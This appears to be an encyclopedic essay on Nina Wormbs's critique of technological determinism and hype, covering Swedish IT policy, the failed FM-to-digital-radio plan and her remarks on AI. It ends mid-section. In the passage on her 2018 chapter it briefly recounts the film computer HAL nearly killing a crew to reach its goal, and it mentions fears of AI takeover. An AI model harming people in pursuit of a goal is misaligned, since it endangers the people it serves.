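# Nina Wormbs on AI hype and the idea that technology is inevitable

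## Who Nina Wormbs is and the debate she writes in

Nina Wormbs, who also publishes as Nina Cyrén Wormbs, is a Swedish historian of technology and a professor at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. She studies what people believe about technology and how those beliefs affect policy. In essays, talks and newspaper articles, she criticises the habit of presenting new technology as unstoppable progress. She argues that this hides political choices and material consequences. She set out the argument at length in *Digital Materiality* (2022), an essay on digital technology in general that treats artificial intelligence (AI) as the latest technology to come with a much older promise.

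### An engineer who became a historian

Wormbs earned a degree in engineering physics at KTH in 1994. In 1997 she completed a licentiate, a Swedish research degree about halfway to a doctorate, with a thesis on how the distribution network for radio and television developed. On her KTH page, *Nina Cyrén Wormbs*, she describes the subject of that thesis as "techno-political decisions on distribution technologies" and their consequences. Her doctoral thesis, *Who loved Tele-X?* (2003), deals with two rival plans for Nordic satellites.

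After her doctorate she studied how engineers had managed the scarcity of the radio spectrum over time, the range of frequencies that broadcasters and others have to share. From 2008 she moved towards climate and the Arctic. She wrote about how scientists observe, calculate and communicate the yearly minimum of the sea ice. She also argued that Arctic environmental assessments have a gap, because the monitoring is natural science while the policy advice is often about society. Since 2019 she has worked with Maria Wolrath Söderberg, a scholar of rhetoric at Södertörn University, on how people, including those who want to live sustainably, justify not acting on climate change.

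Wormbs has ties to both engineering and the state. She became professor in 2019, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences elected her a fellow in December 2022, according to KTH's *Nina Wormb's new Fellow of the Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences* (2022). She sat on the board of the Nobel Museum from 2011 to 2019 and served two periods on the Swedish Broadcasting Commission, which checks programmes against the broadcasting rules. In 2013–14 she led an inquiry into digital radio for the minister of culture. She has also advised the Swedish Polar Research Secretariat and the Royal Library. In KTH's *Humanities important in a world of climate change* (2025), she said that historians at KTH sometimes sum up their purpose as "wiser engineers". The phrase fits her own position fairly well, since she wants engineers to know more history but does not object to engineering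 itself.

Much of her writing for the general public appears in the two large Stockholm dailies, Dagens Nyheter and Svenska Dagbladet. The titles in KTH's *Publications by Nina Cyrén Wormbs* range from Sputnik to the drawbacks of remote work and the male dominance of Wikipedia. In recent years she has written more about climate than about computers in the newspapers. She also published a book chapter on AI in 2018.

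### Technological determinism

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society must adapt to it. It combines two claims. The first is that each invention leads to the next along a fixed path, whatever people want. The second is that technology is the main force shaping society. A person can accept one claim without the other. For example, someone can believe that the car remade the modern city and still think that voters, planners and companies could have built a different transport system.

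Wormbs objects to a "linear understanding of change", which she calls teleological, meaning that it treats history as moving towards a known end. She argues that people who think this way believe they can project today's trends forward to work out what they ought to do tomorrow. She does not play down the effects of technology, and most of her 2022 essay is about them, including mines, emissions and electronic waste.

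The political scientist Bruce Bimber distinguished three versions of technological determinism. In the normative version, people have let efficiency and productivity replace their other standards for judging technology, so that it appears to run by itself. In the unintended-consequences version, technology has effects that its makers neither foresaw nor controlled. In the much stricter nomological, or law-like, version, a society's existing technology and the laws of nature determine what comes next, and social arrangements follow.

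Bimber thinks only the nomological version should be called technological determinism. The normative version depends on human attitudes, so technology doesn't determine the outcome, and unforeseen effects show only that people predict badly. According to The Frailest Thing's *Does Technology Drive History?*, a blogger's review of the 1994 essay collection of the same title, Bimber also finds any theory of history that meets the nomological standard implausible. He would rather drop the term from the debate.

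By that standard very few ministers or company directors are determinists, but plenty of them talk as if they were. Another distinction from the same collection is more useful here, between determinism as a fact about history and determinism as a belief. Rosalind Williams, one of the contributors, concludes that people, not machines, create technological determinism, and she wants readers to ask whose interests the idea serves. The historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen make the related point that even if technology does not drive history, it matters that influential people believe it does. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with their point.

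Wormbs studies the belief that technology is inevitable. She writes that ideas about what a technology could do matter enormously for which technologies people choose to invest in and refine. If she is right, refuting determinism as a theory of history settles little, because a false belief can still influence what people fund.

### Hype

Hype consists of claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence and attract attention, money or political support. It often accompanies determinism, which concerns whether anybody has a choice about a technology, but the two are separate. A salesman can exaggerate what a product can do without calling it inevitable.

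The most careful definition of hype comes from the philosopher Kristen Intemann, who wrote about science communication in general. In *Understanding the Problem of “Hype”* (2020), she defines it as exaggerating a technology's benefits, or the evidence for them, in a way that obscures its risks or invites conclusions the evidence so far does not support. One of her examples is the press coverage of a Stanford trial of stem cells in stroke patients. The researchers had designed the eighteen-patient trial to test only safety. The coverage focused on a wheelchair user who could walk again, although six of the patients had suffered serious adverse effects. Because such coverage can mislead readers without anyone lying, Intemann distinguishes hype from fraud, such as the invented capabilities of the blood-testing company Theranos. She also distinguishes it from alarmism, which exaggerates the dangers.

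Not every bold forecast is hype, either. Investors and governments need predictions, and any prediction goes beyond the evidence. Intemann argues that how far it may go depends on the audience and on how much harm a mistake would do. Reviewers of a grant application can discount a little enthusiasm. The public could not easily do so in 2020, when heads of state promoted the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine against COVID-19 based on two studies with fewer than forty patients each. People with lupus who relied on the drug then had trouble getting it.

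Honest optimism, on this account, is a hopeful forecast from someone who is open about the evidence and the risks. Whether a claim is hype depends on the evidence available when someone made it, regardless of whether it later proves right or wrong. A person who oversold a technology was therefore still hyping it, even if the technology later succeeds. Deciding how much evidence is enough requires a value judgement, so critics who call a claim hype ought to say what standard they are applying.

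Writers on AI use narrower or more political definitions. The philosopher Adriana Placani describes hype as "the misrepresentation and overinflation of AI capabilities and performance", and *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) adopts her wording. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) emphasizes power, arguing that hype always benefits some actors and harms others, and that actors are unequally able to spread it. Intemann's definition does not require this of all hype. Whether a particular exaggeration has winners and losers has to be determined case by case.

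### Sweden's information technology policy after 1994

The Swedish state has its own history of enthusiasm for computers. The centre-right government appointed a national commission on information technology (IT) on 17 March 1994, a date given in the Swedish IT Commission's *Changing Times, Changing Conditions* (1998). The prime minister, Carl Bildt, chaired the commission. Bildt had already told the engineering academy, which later elected Wormbs, that Sweden should be among the world's leaders in every use of IT by 2010, as he recalled in *Tal på Ingenjörsvetenskapsakademien* (1998). The commission's first report was titled *Informationsteknologin: Vingar åt människans förmåga*, "Information technology: wings to human ability". According to Internetmuseum's *Swedish government forms the IT Commission*, a new foundation received a billion kronor for IT projects, mainly in schools. Three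 more commissions followed, the last of which closed in May 2003.

For *Autonoma krafter och anpassade människor* ("Autonomous forces and adapted people"), the political scientist Patrik Hall (2004) read a large sample of the official documents from this decade. Their core message, as he reconstructs it, was that IT was carrying Sweden into a new society through a development nobody could influence. He found no one in the material who questioned this. He finds it odd that the commission, in its 1994 report, wanted the state to speed up a development that, in the commission's own words, would sooner or later come by itself. This reminded him of the contradictory theories of revolution within Marxism.

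The documents suggest that people hurried a change they saw as inevitable because other countries might get there first. In a parliamentary debate in 2000, one speaker put Sweden's lead at six to twelve months. Sweden could still lose that lead, so the belief in inevitability led to a great deal of activity and very little resignation. Wormbs calls this pressure on politicians and business leaders the digital imperative.

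Hall's picture needs some correction. He says that the commission's reports were more excited in tone than ordinary government inquiries, and that he sometimes chose pointed quotations. In 2000 the Swedish Ministry of Industry, Employment and Communications wrote that social, cultural, political and economic circumstances were significant factors in the development of IT, which is close to what a historian of technology would say. Wormbs reads the 1994 report more mildly than Hall does. She grants that the commission treated technology as a tool, but faults the report for its technological optimism. The opening lines support her reading, since in them the commission promises wings only if people use IT properly.

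Swedish academics have arguments of this kind in the daily press as well as in journals. The large newspapers print essays and polemics by researchers in their culture pages, and Wormbs co-wrote a piece on interdisciplinary studies for the culture pages of Dagens Nyheter in April 2024. Foundations also publish essays by researchers. Wormbs's 2022 essay is one of six that Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, published together as its yearbook. The essay on AI in that set is *The Limits of Artificial Intelligence*, in which the philosopher Hans Ruin (2022) questions whether the machines of the time were intelligent at all. Wormbs's essay does not depend on his argument.

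### Studying satellites while the outcome was open

Wormbs came to her doubts about inevitability through the two satellite projects in her thesis. The older one, Nordsat, began as cultural policy. It was meant to broadcast television directly to households across the Nordic countries and so strengthen a common identity. According to Nordic Innovation, supporters such as the Norden Association hoped people would follow each other's cultural and political life. Critics answered that it would cost too much and let in cheap American programmes. While one commission after another delayed Nordsat, the state-owned Swedish Space Corporation started a different satellite project, Tele-X, and argued for it mainly as industrial policy. The two projects were in conflict through the 1980s, and Nordsat was abandoned by the end of the decade. Tele-X was launched from Kourou in French Guiana on 2 April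 1989.

Wormbs began her study of Tele-X at a time when, as she puts it, the technology was "still rather open", and used the conflicts as her way in. Working backwards from the launch would have made the satellite's development look like a tidy line. She borrowed her method from actor-network theory, which traces how people, organisations and machines become tied to one another, without deciding beforehand what counts as technical and what as political. The telecom administrations and the Space Corporation, for instance, saw quite different things in the same satellite, which historians call interpretive flexibility. In a review of the thesis in *Nya avhandlingar*, Nilsson (2004) highlights how people ascribe properties to a new technology that later come to seem natural.

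This is why the method makes historians sceptical about inevitability. A historian who has read the minutes of the losing side knows that competent people once expected another future and had reasons for it. Other historians who have looked closely at where technologies come from generally also find that they are social products open to democratic control, as MIT Press (1994) wrote when presenting the collection that includes Bimber's essay.

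But Thomas Misa, another contributor to that volume, points out that close studies of single projects tend to reveal choice and accident, while broad trends are visible only from further away. The Nordic satellites are a good example. Nordsat's opponents won, yet from the end of 1987 the commercial channel TV3 was broadcasting to Scandinavia by satellite from London, with plenty of imported entertainment. Each project could have turned out differently, but it is less clear that the arrival of foreign commercial television could have been avoided.

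The historian Thomas Hughes, whose work on large technological systems Wormbs used in her licentiate thesis, offers a way to reconcile the two observations with his concept of technological momentum. He argues that people and interests around a system shape it while it is young, but that as it grows it acquires an inertia that makes it behave more and more as determinists expect. On his account, a historian would find much more choice in satellite television in the 1970s than in the telephone network of the same decade.

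## The claim that technology cannot be stopped

Hughes's concept of momentum concerns technical systems, whereas Wormbs, in *Digital Materiality*, looks for the sense of inevitability in the way people talk about progress. She states most of her premises outright but does not set them out as a formal argument, so any list of them is partly a reconstruction.

### From progress to the digital imperative

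Wormbs starts from the habit of crediting progress to science and technology. The idea of progress is older than industry, but she thinks it took a new form in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when change was fast and easy to see. Railways and the telegraph connected distant places so closely that countries had to standardise time. Mains water and sewers improved life in the cities, and then came electric light, aeroplanes, radio and nuclear power. After the Second World War, governments spent more on research to stimulate growth. They were following what is sometimes called the linear model, in which investment in science leads to technology, and technology leads to growth and welfare. Wormbs grants that researchers and politicians now have a more refined picture, but she finds the simple version strong and widespread in society at large.

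People now tell this story about digital technology, which fits it well because computers work at every scale, from the smallest devices to satellites. Almost everyone agrees that digitalisation is beneficial, so some people, Wormbs reports, call it an overriding ideology, "digitalism". She also quotes the phrase "unavoidable and unstoppable" from Nicholas Negroponte, a leading American promoter of digital technology in the 1990s.

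She also argues that the names given to technologies have evolutionary associations and hint at a natural line of development. Mobile networks come as 3G, 4G and 5G, phones have rising model numbers, and software arrives in new versions. Her word for "natural" in the Swedish original, *Det digitalas materialitet* (2022), is *naturenlig*, roughly "in accordance with nature". People also tend to think of a new technology as essentially better than the old one regardless of how it performs, even though many of them have struggled with buggy updates.

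In the 1960s Gordon Moore, later the head of Intel, noted that the number of components on a chip was doubling every twelve months. Disk storage, bandwidth and optical fibre have similar growth curves, known as Kryder's, Nielsen's and Keck's laws. Wormbs writes that people extend such curves to find out what they should do, and that if they are quick they may "even get ahead of history by making the right decision".

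A politician who opposes digitalisation will be called reactionary. Wormbs thinks this is why people can speak of a "digital cultural policy" when they only mean one that is better and more modern than the old one. She calls this pressure the digital imperative, because digitalisation appears to demand action. The term goes back to her 2010 chapter in the book *Efter The Pirate Bay* ("After The Pirate Bay").

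Wormbs at most implies two further steps. The first is that once everybody agrees on the direction, the only question left is who gets there first. Her remark about getting ahead of history suggests this, as does the advertisement that opens her discussion, in which the telecom company Telenor urged customers to change phones and be "first into the future". The second is that the hurry crowds out political choice. She never says this, but it is a fair reading of the cultural policy example, where an adjective takes the place of a decision about what the policy is for.

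### Which premises hold up

Wormbs's point about curves is weak if she means it as a criticism of forecasting. Chip makers kept fitting more components onto each chip for decades, and a company that planned for this in 1970 planned well. Her stronger point concerns the word "should". She compares Moore's law with *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report that used exponential curves of population, industry and food to warn of disaster. Its readers saw a threat in the same shape that the electronics industry regards as an asset. Deciding whether to welcome a curve therefore takes a value judgement that the curve itself doesn't contain.

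The argument from generations is harder to assess. The numbers reflect real improvements, and a phone owner who moves from 3G to 4G does get a faster connection. But engineers, companies and regulators have to agree on a standard before anyone can number it, and the number makes their negotiations easy to forget. Wormbs knows the subject of standardisation well, and KTH lists a chapter of hers on its role as a form of regulation in early European broadcasting. But she offers no evidence that the numbering persuades anyone, and it may just be a convenient label for something people wanted anyway.

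Her claim about politicians is the easiest to check, because in 2015 a Swedish minister did oppose a large digitalisation project that Wormbs had written the plan for.

### The plan to switch off FM

By 2013 Wormbs had already questioned the idea of a natural technology shift in an article and named the digital imperative. On 25 July that year the centre-right government appointed her to coordinate the radio industry's move from analogue FM to digital broadcasting from masts on the ground. The government had already set the direction for her inquiry, called Digitalradiosamordningen ("the digital radio coordination"). The inquiry's English summary, *Roadmap to Digitalize Terrestrial Radio in Sweden* (2014), describes the assignment as proposing "how to digitalize terrestrial radio, not why".

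The full plan is Digitalradiosamordningen's *Från analog till digital marksänd radio* (2014). Under its timetable the public broadcaster, Swedish Radio, and the commercial companies would launch their digital channels together by the end of 2016, using a standard called DAB+, once the transmitters reached 70 per cent of the population. Swedish Radio's network would reach 99.8 per cent in 2020, the same as FM. The government would then check four conditions:

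- Swedish Radio's digital network has the same coverage as its FM network and meets the requirements for emergencies.
- Half of all radio listeners use a digital platform every day.
- The digital network offers a wider choice of programmes than FM.
- Car owners have affordable and practical ways to convert their radios.

FM broadcasts by Swedish Radio and the commercial stations would end in 2022 if the country met all four conditions, and in 2024 if it did not. The media authority was to review the conditions themselves in 2018, and the government would formally set the date, so there was some room to reconsider. Still, the plan clearly turned the question of whether to end FM into a question of when.

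Digitalradiosamordningen expected the switch to make listeners scrap up to ten million FM receivers early, and about 3.5 million vehicles would have needed some kind of conversion. Swedish Radio would have had to broadcast on both networks for years, at an extra cost of 445 million kronor, which it would have borrowed from the state. Running FM until 2024 would have added another 200 million, but its distribution costs would eventually have fallen from 160 to 100 million a year.

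Wormbs had been asked how to make the change, but she also devoted a chapter to the reasons for it because she had found that many people did not know them. Her reasons were largely political. The FM band was full, and many towns had only six channels, two of them commercial. Two companies dominated commercial radio, and DAB+ had space for thirty national commercial channels. She also wanted a network that did not depend on the mobile operators and that people could use without a subscription and without leaving a record of what they had listened to. According to The Local, she argued in Dagens Nyheter that radio should have its own digital platform, open to everyone everywhere at no extra charge.

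The plan partly supports and partly undercuts the idea that technology is inevitable. Wormbs departed from determinism when she wrote that Sweden could leave radio on FM, where it had been since the 1950s, or let it develop digitally on the internet. She also wanted parliament to make the decision because the change was so far-reaching. But she immediately added that doing nothing carried considerable technical, economic and social risks, and perhaps democratic ones in the long run. To the objection that nobody knows what will happen tomorrow, she replied that on that argument we could never change anything. A historian could reasonably cite this passage as an example of the digital imperative in Swedish government reports.

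### How the plan failed

The National Audit Office had begun examining the switch while Wormbs was still at work. Its report was titled *Digitalradio – varför och för vem?* ("Digital radio: why and for whom?"), and Parliament's Committee on the Constitution (Konstitutionsutskottet) summarised the findings in *Riksrevisionens rapport om digitalradio* (2016). The auditors estimated that the costs to society would probably exceed the benefits, even over fifty years. They doubted that listeners wanted more channels. They also thought the technical alternatives to DAB+ should have been re-examined, since some experts expected internet-based technology to dominate.

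The auditors most sharply criticized the condition that half of all listeners should use a digital platform. If half the population listened over the internet and the other half on FM, the country would meet the condition without anyone owning a DAB+ radio. But the auditors didn't consider questions such as media diversity and independence, which made up a good part of Wormbs's case, so a poor result in their calculation doesn't settle whether those aims were worth the money.

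In June 2015 the new government of Social Democrats and Greens dropped the plan. *Swedish government says no to DAB+ switchover*, by the radio consultant Cridland (2015), contains the full statement by the culture minister, Alice Bah Kuhnke. The armed forces and the civil contingencies agency had warned that the switch could harm emergency broadcasts, and the transport agency was unsure about coverage at sea. The two big commercial companies disagreed over their FM licences, and nobody could show that the public was asking for digital radio. The minister wrote that FM together with internet radio was not "lacking in such a way as to motivate a switchover". According to Konstitutionsutskottet, the government based its decision on the consultation responses as a whole and not on the audit, although some of the objections were the same.

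Swedish Radio's director general, Cilla Benkö, answered that Sweden was "holding on to old technology" and risked losing its place among Europe's leading radio countries. This is very close to the accusation Wormbs describes. Taken literally, Wormbs's claim holds, since the minister was told she was behind the times when she refused a digital project. But the accusation did not change the decision. If the digital imperative means that politicians are unable to say no, the radio case counts against it, because a round of consultation and a sceptical minister were enough to stop the project.

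Other countries chose differently. Norway began moving its larger stations off FM in January 2017, region by region, starting with Nordland, while many small local stations stayed, according to Cridland's *Norway switches from FM to DAB+*. In Britain, the BBC had long promised to give up FM for digital radio but then withdrew the promise, according to The Conversation. Three neighbouring countries with access to the same technology adopted different policies, which is difficult to reconcile with the idea that technology follows a single natural path.

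Sweden did not stop digital radio completely, though. The government left the question open, and Mediemyndigheten (2023), the Swedish media authority, later surveyed the field again. Listeners were already moving to the internet before the decision, which did not require government approval. The politicians controlled only one network and whether the radios in people's kitchens and cars would keep working.

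The episode complicates Wormbs's position, though it does not make her a hypocrite. She accepted an assignment that had already settled the answer, adopted the government's target of 2022 and found no reason to depart from it. She then defended the plan with aims that voters can weigh and reject, which is how she thinks people should discuss technology. Her 2022 essay unfortunately leaves out the inquiry. The essay therefore misses a point the inquiry illustrates, that an imperative can be built into the terms of an assignment, whatever the person carrying it out believes.

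### Television, where the switch went through

Sweden's switch to digital television is an earlier example. In December 1996 the government proposed in *Digitala TV-sändningar* (1996) to introduce digital broadcasts in steps, starting in a number of places. After each step the state could decide whether and how to continue. Roughly a decade later, Swedish households received a leaflet titled *Dags att digitalisera!* ("Time to digitalise!"). It opens with the news that parliament has decided that the whole country must switch by 1 February 2008. The next sentence calls the switch "ett naturligt teknikskifte", a natural technology shift.

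Wormbs's 2006 article on the subject is titled *Ett naturligt teknikskifte? Exemplet marksänd tv*, which repeats the phrase with a question mark and adds "the example of terrestrial television". She may not have had this particular leaflet in mind, but she was evidently questioning the wording, which describes a change decided by a vote in parliament as natural. Yet eight years after the article, she opened the case for digital radio with the leaflet's first argument, that the analogue network is full and digital technology makes room for more channels. The argument may well have been sound both times. A shortage of frequencies is a real constraint, but it doesn't settle whether people want more channels or what they would give up to get them.

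### Momentum and competition

The television case also shows the strength of Hughes's idea of technological momentum as an objection to Wormbs. In 1996 the state could have stopped after the first few towns. Once companies had built the network and millions of households had bought new equipment, turning back would have been expensive and rather pointless. By 2007 it was fairly accurate to call digital television unstoppable. Criticism like Wormbs's is therefore most useful early on, when people know least about what the technology will do.

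However, momentum does not always favour new technology. FM radio had momentum because of its millions of receivers and its place in the emergency system, and this helped it defeat digital radio. Hughes's concept therefore does not support the belief that newer systems must win, but it does suggest that Wormbs puts too much weight on stories. Swedish enthusiasm for digital technology was about as strong for radio as for television, but the amount people had already invested in the alternatives differed.

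Competition poses a more serious problem for her. Suppose several companies are developing a risky technology, and each would prefer to go slower if the others did too. A company that slows down alone loses customers and staff, and the technology arrives anyway. Each company can then truthfully say that it cannot stop the development, although all of them together could. States can be in the same position. This situation can arise even if nobody holds false beliefs about history, and correcting people's beliefs would not remove it.

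How much a country loses by falling behind depends on the technology. Sweden lost little when Norway changed its radio network and Sweden did not, because Norway's new network did not make Sweden's worse. With weapons, or with a product where the first company takes most of the market, a late start can be a serious disadvantage. So when someone warns about falling behind, it makes sense to ask what exactly the country would lose by coming second. The Swedish IT enthusiasts who feared losing their country's lead seldom had to answer that question.

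### Artificial intelligence as a test

Wormbs's 2022 essay mentions AI only briefly, so applying her argument to AI goes further than she does there. One test is the roadmap of November 2024, in which the government-appointed Swedish AI Commission warned that Sweden was falling behind comparable countries and called for rapid action. As in the 1990s, the urgency comes from the comparison with other countries. The warning could still be right, since a country can be behind in computing capacity or skills, and the commission put forward proposals that parliament could accept or refuse. Wormbs's argument is useful here mainly as a reason to ask what the AI is for before asking how quickly Sweden can have it.

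The claim that technology can be stopped is harder to defend for the companies that build the most advanced models. Their managers can decide to delay a model, so in that sense the next one is not inevitable. But if their rivals carry on, one company's delay may change little except which of them builds such a model first.

If one company paused and the field hardly slowed, that would be evidence of competition between companies. It would not show that technology develops by its own logic, because a pause might have a large effect if every leading developer took part, though no company can make that decision for the others.

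## Inflated expectations and what she says about AI

Companies and governments compete over a technology because of what they expect from it, and Wormbs examines those expectations in their own right. In her 2022 essay, she distinguishes the characteristics of a technology that people can study or develop from its "conceptualised characteristics", the properties people believe it has. These are only partially observable and may be true, false or something in between.

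### What people believe about the digital

According to Wormbs, people think of digital technology as clean, efficient, truthful and weightless. Most of these beliefs have some basis in fact. The technology seems clean because a digital signal consists only of ones and zeroes, and because people notice when the crackle disappears from music or the television picture turns sharp. It seems efficient because it can save bandwidth or power. It seems truthful because nobody imagines that a one could pass for a zero, and because digital systems can correct errors in the signal. The idea of weightlessness was widespread in the 1990s. In 1995 Negroponte, the promoter who called digital development unstoppable, described the technology as free of both weight and friction.

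People go wrong when they attribute these properties of the signal to everything that depends on it. Wormbs contrasts the tidy image of the technology with digitalisation as a change in society, which she finds ambiguous. Efficiency, for example, saves money only if nobody uses up the capacity it frees. Although she does not take the point this far, a network that delivers every bit correctly can still deliver false information. Because these beliefs are partly right, they are probably harder to correct than plain errors.

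Her main example is Telenor's advertising. The company's 2020 campaign showed the future as a colourful mixture of screens, horses, hay, robots, and cyborgs with rollers in their hair. In a film for streamed television, the main character's apartment was a tiny capsule that walked through a beautiful landscape on long robot legs. In the 2021 campaign, being first into the future meant waking up to small flying robots that help with washing and to good news delivered in the bath. The film ended by promising that with 5G "anything can happen".

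This probably does not count as hype in Intemann's sense, since few viewers will have expected the robots and the slogan contains nothing that anyone could check. Wormbs is more interested in the beliefs behind the films. These are that the new network opens up a future nobody can yet guess, that the phone is the way into it, and that streamed data is like air, needed always and everywhere. Customers also demand constant, uninterrupted access and good resolution wherever they are, though they seldom put these demands into words. She argues that the beliefs and demands together drive changes in the technology, while sustainability stays almost invisible. The films illustrate her argument well, but they are weak evidence for it, because she does not show that they persuaded anyone to buy a phone.

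### How expectations attract money

Four years earlier, Wormbs had described part of how beliefs steer investment. Her chapter "Om ny teknik för framtiden" ("On new technology for the future") appeared in the 2018 anthology *Livet med AI* ("Life with AI"), published by the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research. In it, she writes that Moore's law began as an observation about chips and became a target for the industry. She calls talk about the future performative, meaning it helps create the future it describes. If enough people expect something to happen, they start acting to support it or cope with it. Forecasts of energy reserves work the same way when they guide investment in technology for finding and extracting the energy.

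This makes hype difficult to judge afterwards. When a forecast attracts the money that makes it come true, its success does not show that the forecaster had good evidence. Judging a claim by the evidence available when it was made, as Intemann proposes, avoids this problem.

High expectations do not always produce the technology people hope for, however, as an example in the same chapter shows. In 1958 Ford sketched the Nucleon, a car with a small nuclear reactor at the back instead of a combustion engine. Hopes for civilian nuclear power were high at the time, and enormous investments led to power stations in many countries, but not to nuclear cars. Wormbs does not compare the Nucleon with Moore's law, but the comparison suggests a limit to her claim. Beliefs influence what engineers try to build, but whether they succeed also depends on physics, cost and safety.

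### The 2018 chapter

The six-page chapter was prompted by AI but is mostly about how people receive new technology. Wormbs begins by noting that everyone is talking about AI although nobody knows what more of it would mean in everyday life. The fear that machines will take people's jobs is old. English textile workers protested against mechanised looms in the 1810s, and the worry returned with the computers of the 1950s and again with digitalisation. She writes that people also fear that AI will take over the world.

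Wormbs does not use this list to dismiss AI as one more false alarm, and her two longer examples would hardly support that conclusion. Nuclear technology disappointed those who hoped for an eternal source of energy, but she says it also gave humanity the means to destroy itself. Several hopes for civilian uses of space came to nothing, but she finds it hard to imagine modern societies without satellites. People who predicted that these technologies would change the world were right, even if they were often wrong about how.

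She then spends a good part of the chapter on films. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL nearly kills the whole crew because it does everything it can to reach its programmed goal. In *Alien: Covenant*, the makers of a newer android have left out the goal-driven part of an older model because that part had unwanted consequences. Wormbs calls the purposefulness of computers one of the central questions in AI. She does not say how likely real machines are to behave like the ones in the films.

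Her practical concern is who leads the discussion. Forecasters often use the Delphi method, which means asking experts what they think will happen. Wormbs objects that these experts often represent interests that are already strong, so society gets more of what it already has. They also tend to know only their own field and little about how societies change. She prefers broad and impartial assessments, such as those the Office of Technology Assessment gave the US Congress until 1995, or those of Sweden's government inquiries, which she says have at least historically been knowledgeable and thoughtful. Her own inquiry into digital radio, which had to propose how and not why, suggests that such inquiries are not always as free as she makes them sound. A discussion of AI also needs experts with a stake in it, because the people who build the systems often know the most about them.

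Wormbs thinks the pressure she earlier called the digital imperative is perhaps a more important problem, because it makes it hard to discuss new technology in a balanced way. She finds this slightly paradoxical, since people reject new technology all the time. Most ideas never get beyond someone's head, a sheet of paper or a patent. She argues that a good discussion of AI should start with a reminder that we constantly can and must reject technology.

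This is true but proves less than she seems to want. Most failed inventions fail because nobody will pay for them. Turning down a technology that rich companies are already building and many people want to use is quite different, and the chapter offers little on how a society would do it.

She also discusses the word "intelligence". Everybody wants to be intelligent, but many people associate high intelligence with a lack of empathy, and this double meaning becomes more complicated when people apply the word to machines. She predicts that what counts as AI will change as new techniques acquire the label and older ones lose it, and she wonders whether pattern recognition, self-driving cars or flawless translation should count. She did not yet use the term "conceptualised characteristics", but the passage shows how the concept could apply to AI, since calling a machine AI attributes intelligence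 to it before anyone has tested it.

At the end, Wormbs turns to robots that wash people in care homes or help children with their homework. She thinks it may be more important to ask how we want such machines to be than how to react to them. People usually discuss the second question, as if the machines' properties were already fixed. But we are the ones who will make them, she points out, adding "Än så länge" ("so far"). That may be a joke, but with it she concedes that her argument depends on people remaining in charge of making the machines.

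### One sentence in 2022, and little since

In the 2022 essay, Wormbs turns to AI right after the Telenor films. Digital technology has produced many images of the future aimed at politicians, corporate managers and citizens, and she names AI as the latest. She writes that it now serves "to prop up almost every idea of tomorrow's world". Her point is about how people use the concept. She does not predict what AI will be able to do, or name any plan or company that relies on it. Her web references date from January 2022, ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

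The public record of her views on AI since then is thin. On 27 November 2024 she took part in a debate at KTH with the philosopher Jonna Bornemark. The starting point, according to Stockholm University's announcement, *Digital Futures for Education* (2024), would be how we speak about AI and its consequences. The announcement also raised the question of how suitable measurement and cost-benefit analysis are when uncertainty is high, but that wording came from the organisers. Digital Futures, the research centre behind the event, later published a short summary, *Seminar Recap*, which does not quote Wormbs. According to the summary, she spoke about the material and social consequences of digitalisation and about the promises and challenges of data-driven practices, and both speakers stressed that people need opportunities to develop and train their professional judgement as automation spreads.

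Wormbs's KTH publication list, as of December 2025, includes "Människa / Cyborg" ("Human / Cyborg"), a six-page piece published that year in the magazine *Essä*. It may well touch on AI, but the title alone doesn't show what she thinks about it, and she was already writing on the theme in 2006, when Svenska Dagbladet published her article "Människa och maskin oskiljaktiga" ("Human and machine inseparable"). The list contains no newspaper article from after 2022 with AI in its title, though some entries are blank.

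Anyone who cites Wormbs as a critic of today's AI is therefore relying mainly on a chapter and a sentence that are older than today's systems. It would also be a mistake to attribute her colleagues' opinions to her. Wickberg, for example, has co-written research with her, but the argument about AI companies in *The threat of a hostile AI turns into a PR stunt* (2023) is his own.

### Häggström's warning and Ruin's doubt

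Olle Häggström, a professor of mathematical statistics, also contributed to the 2018 anthology, where he treated advanced AI as a serious risk. He became more worried over the following years. In the afterword to the 2023 edition of his book *Tänkande maskiner* ("Thinking machines"), he described the progress since 2021 as a "tekniksprång", a technological leap. He expected AI to change society profoundly within one or two decades, perhaps sooner, with consequences ranging from almost unlimited good to human extinction.

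Häggström dates the new era to the release of ChatGPT, but he describes it as a more convenient way to use language models that OpenAI already had. He considers GPT-4, released in March 2023, the larger breakthrough. It did very well on an American bar exam, among other things. Public attention was therefore a poor guide to technical progress. In the first edition, Häggström had also assumed that machines would compete with manual workers first, but by 2023 he thought a plumber's job was probably safer than a lawyer's.

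In January 2026 Häggström wrote in the Swedish magazine Opulens that forceful intervention was needed to curb the race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The author Patrik Stigsson disagreed in a reply the following month. Häggström's position shows that a person can believe AI will have enormous effects without being a determinist, since calling for intervention would make no sense if nobody could influence the outcome.

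He and Wormbs mostly ask different questions. She places the fear of a machine takeover in a long history of reactions to technology, whereas he tries to work out whether the fear is justified. The history can't settle that, because weavers' fear of the mechanised loom is not evidence of what a much more capable machine would do. Wormbs's own example of the atomic bomb also shows that people are sometimes right to be afraid.

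Hans Ruin's doubt is philosophical and draws on John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a machine gives sensible answers in Chinese by shuffling symbols that mean nothing to it. In 2022 he argued that translation software and self-driving vehicles showed how intelligent their creators were but understood nothing themselves. He therefore criticized Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark, two Swedes who have written bestsellers about a coming superintelligence. He comes closest to Wormbs when he says that the impression that AI was about to reveal the essence of the soul, or create a new form of life, brought media attention and so more funding.

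Ruin and Häggström agree that the breakthrough came only when engineers, who had tried for decades to build human ways of thinking into computers, let the machines learn from huge amounts of data. Ruin sees this as a reason not to call the result intelligence, while Häggström expects more from it because developers can keep adding data and computing power. The two conclusions are compatible. If understanding requires awareness, as Searle holds, no performance can prove that a machine understands, but a machine without understanding could still do most of what Häggström worries about.

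The same breakthrough complicates Wormbs's remark that we are the ones who make the machines. Developers choose the data and computing power but do not program each ability, so deciding how we want the machines to be is only part of making them.

### Capability and economic effect

The word "hype" covers claims about both what AI systems can do and how they benefit the economy, and evidence of their capabilities does not show that they bring those benefits.

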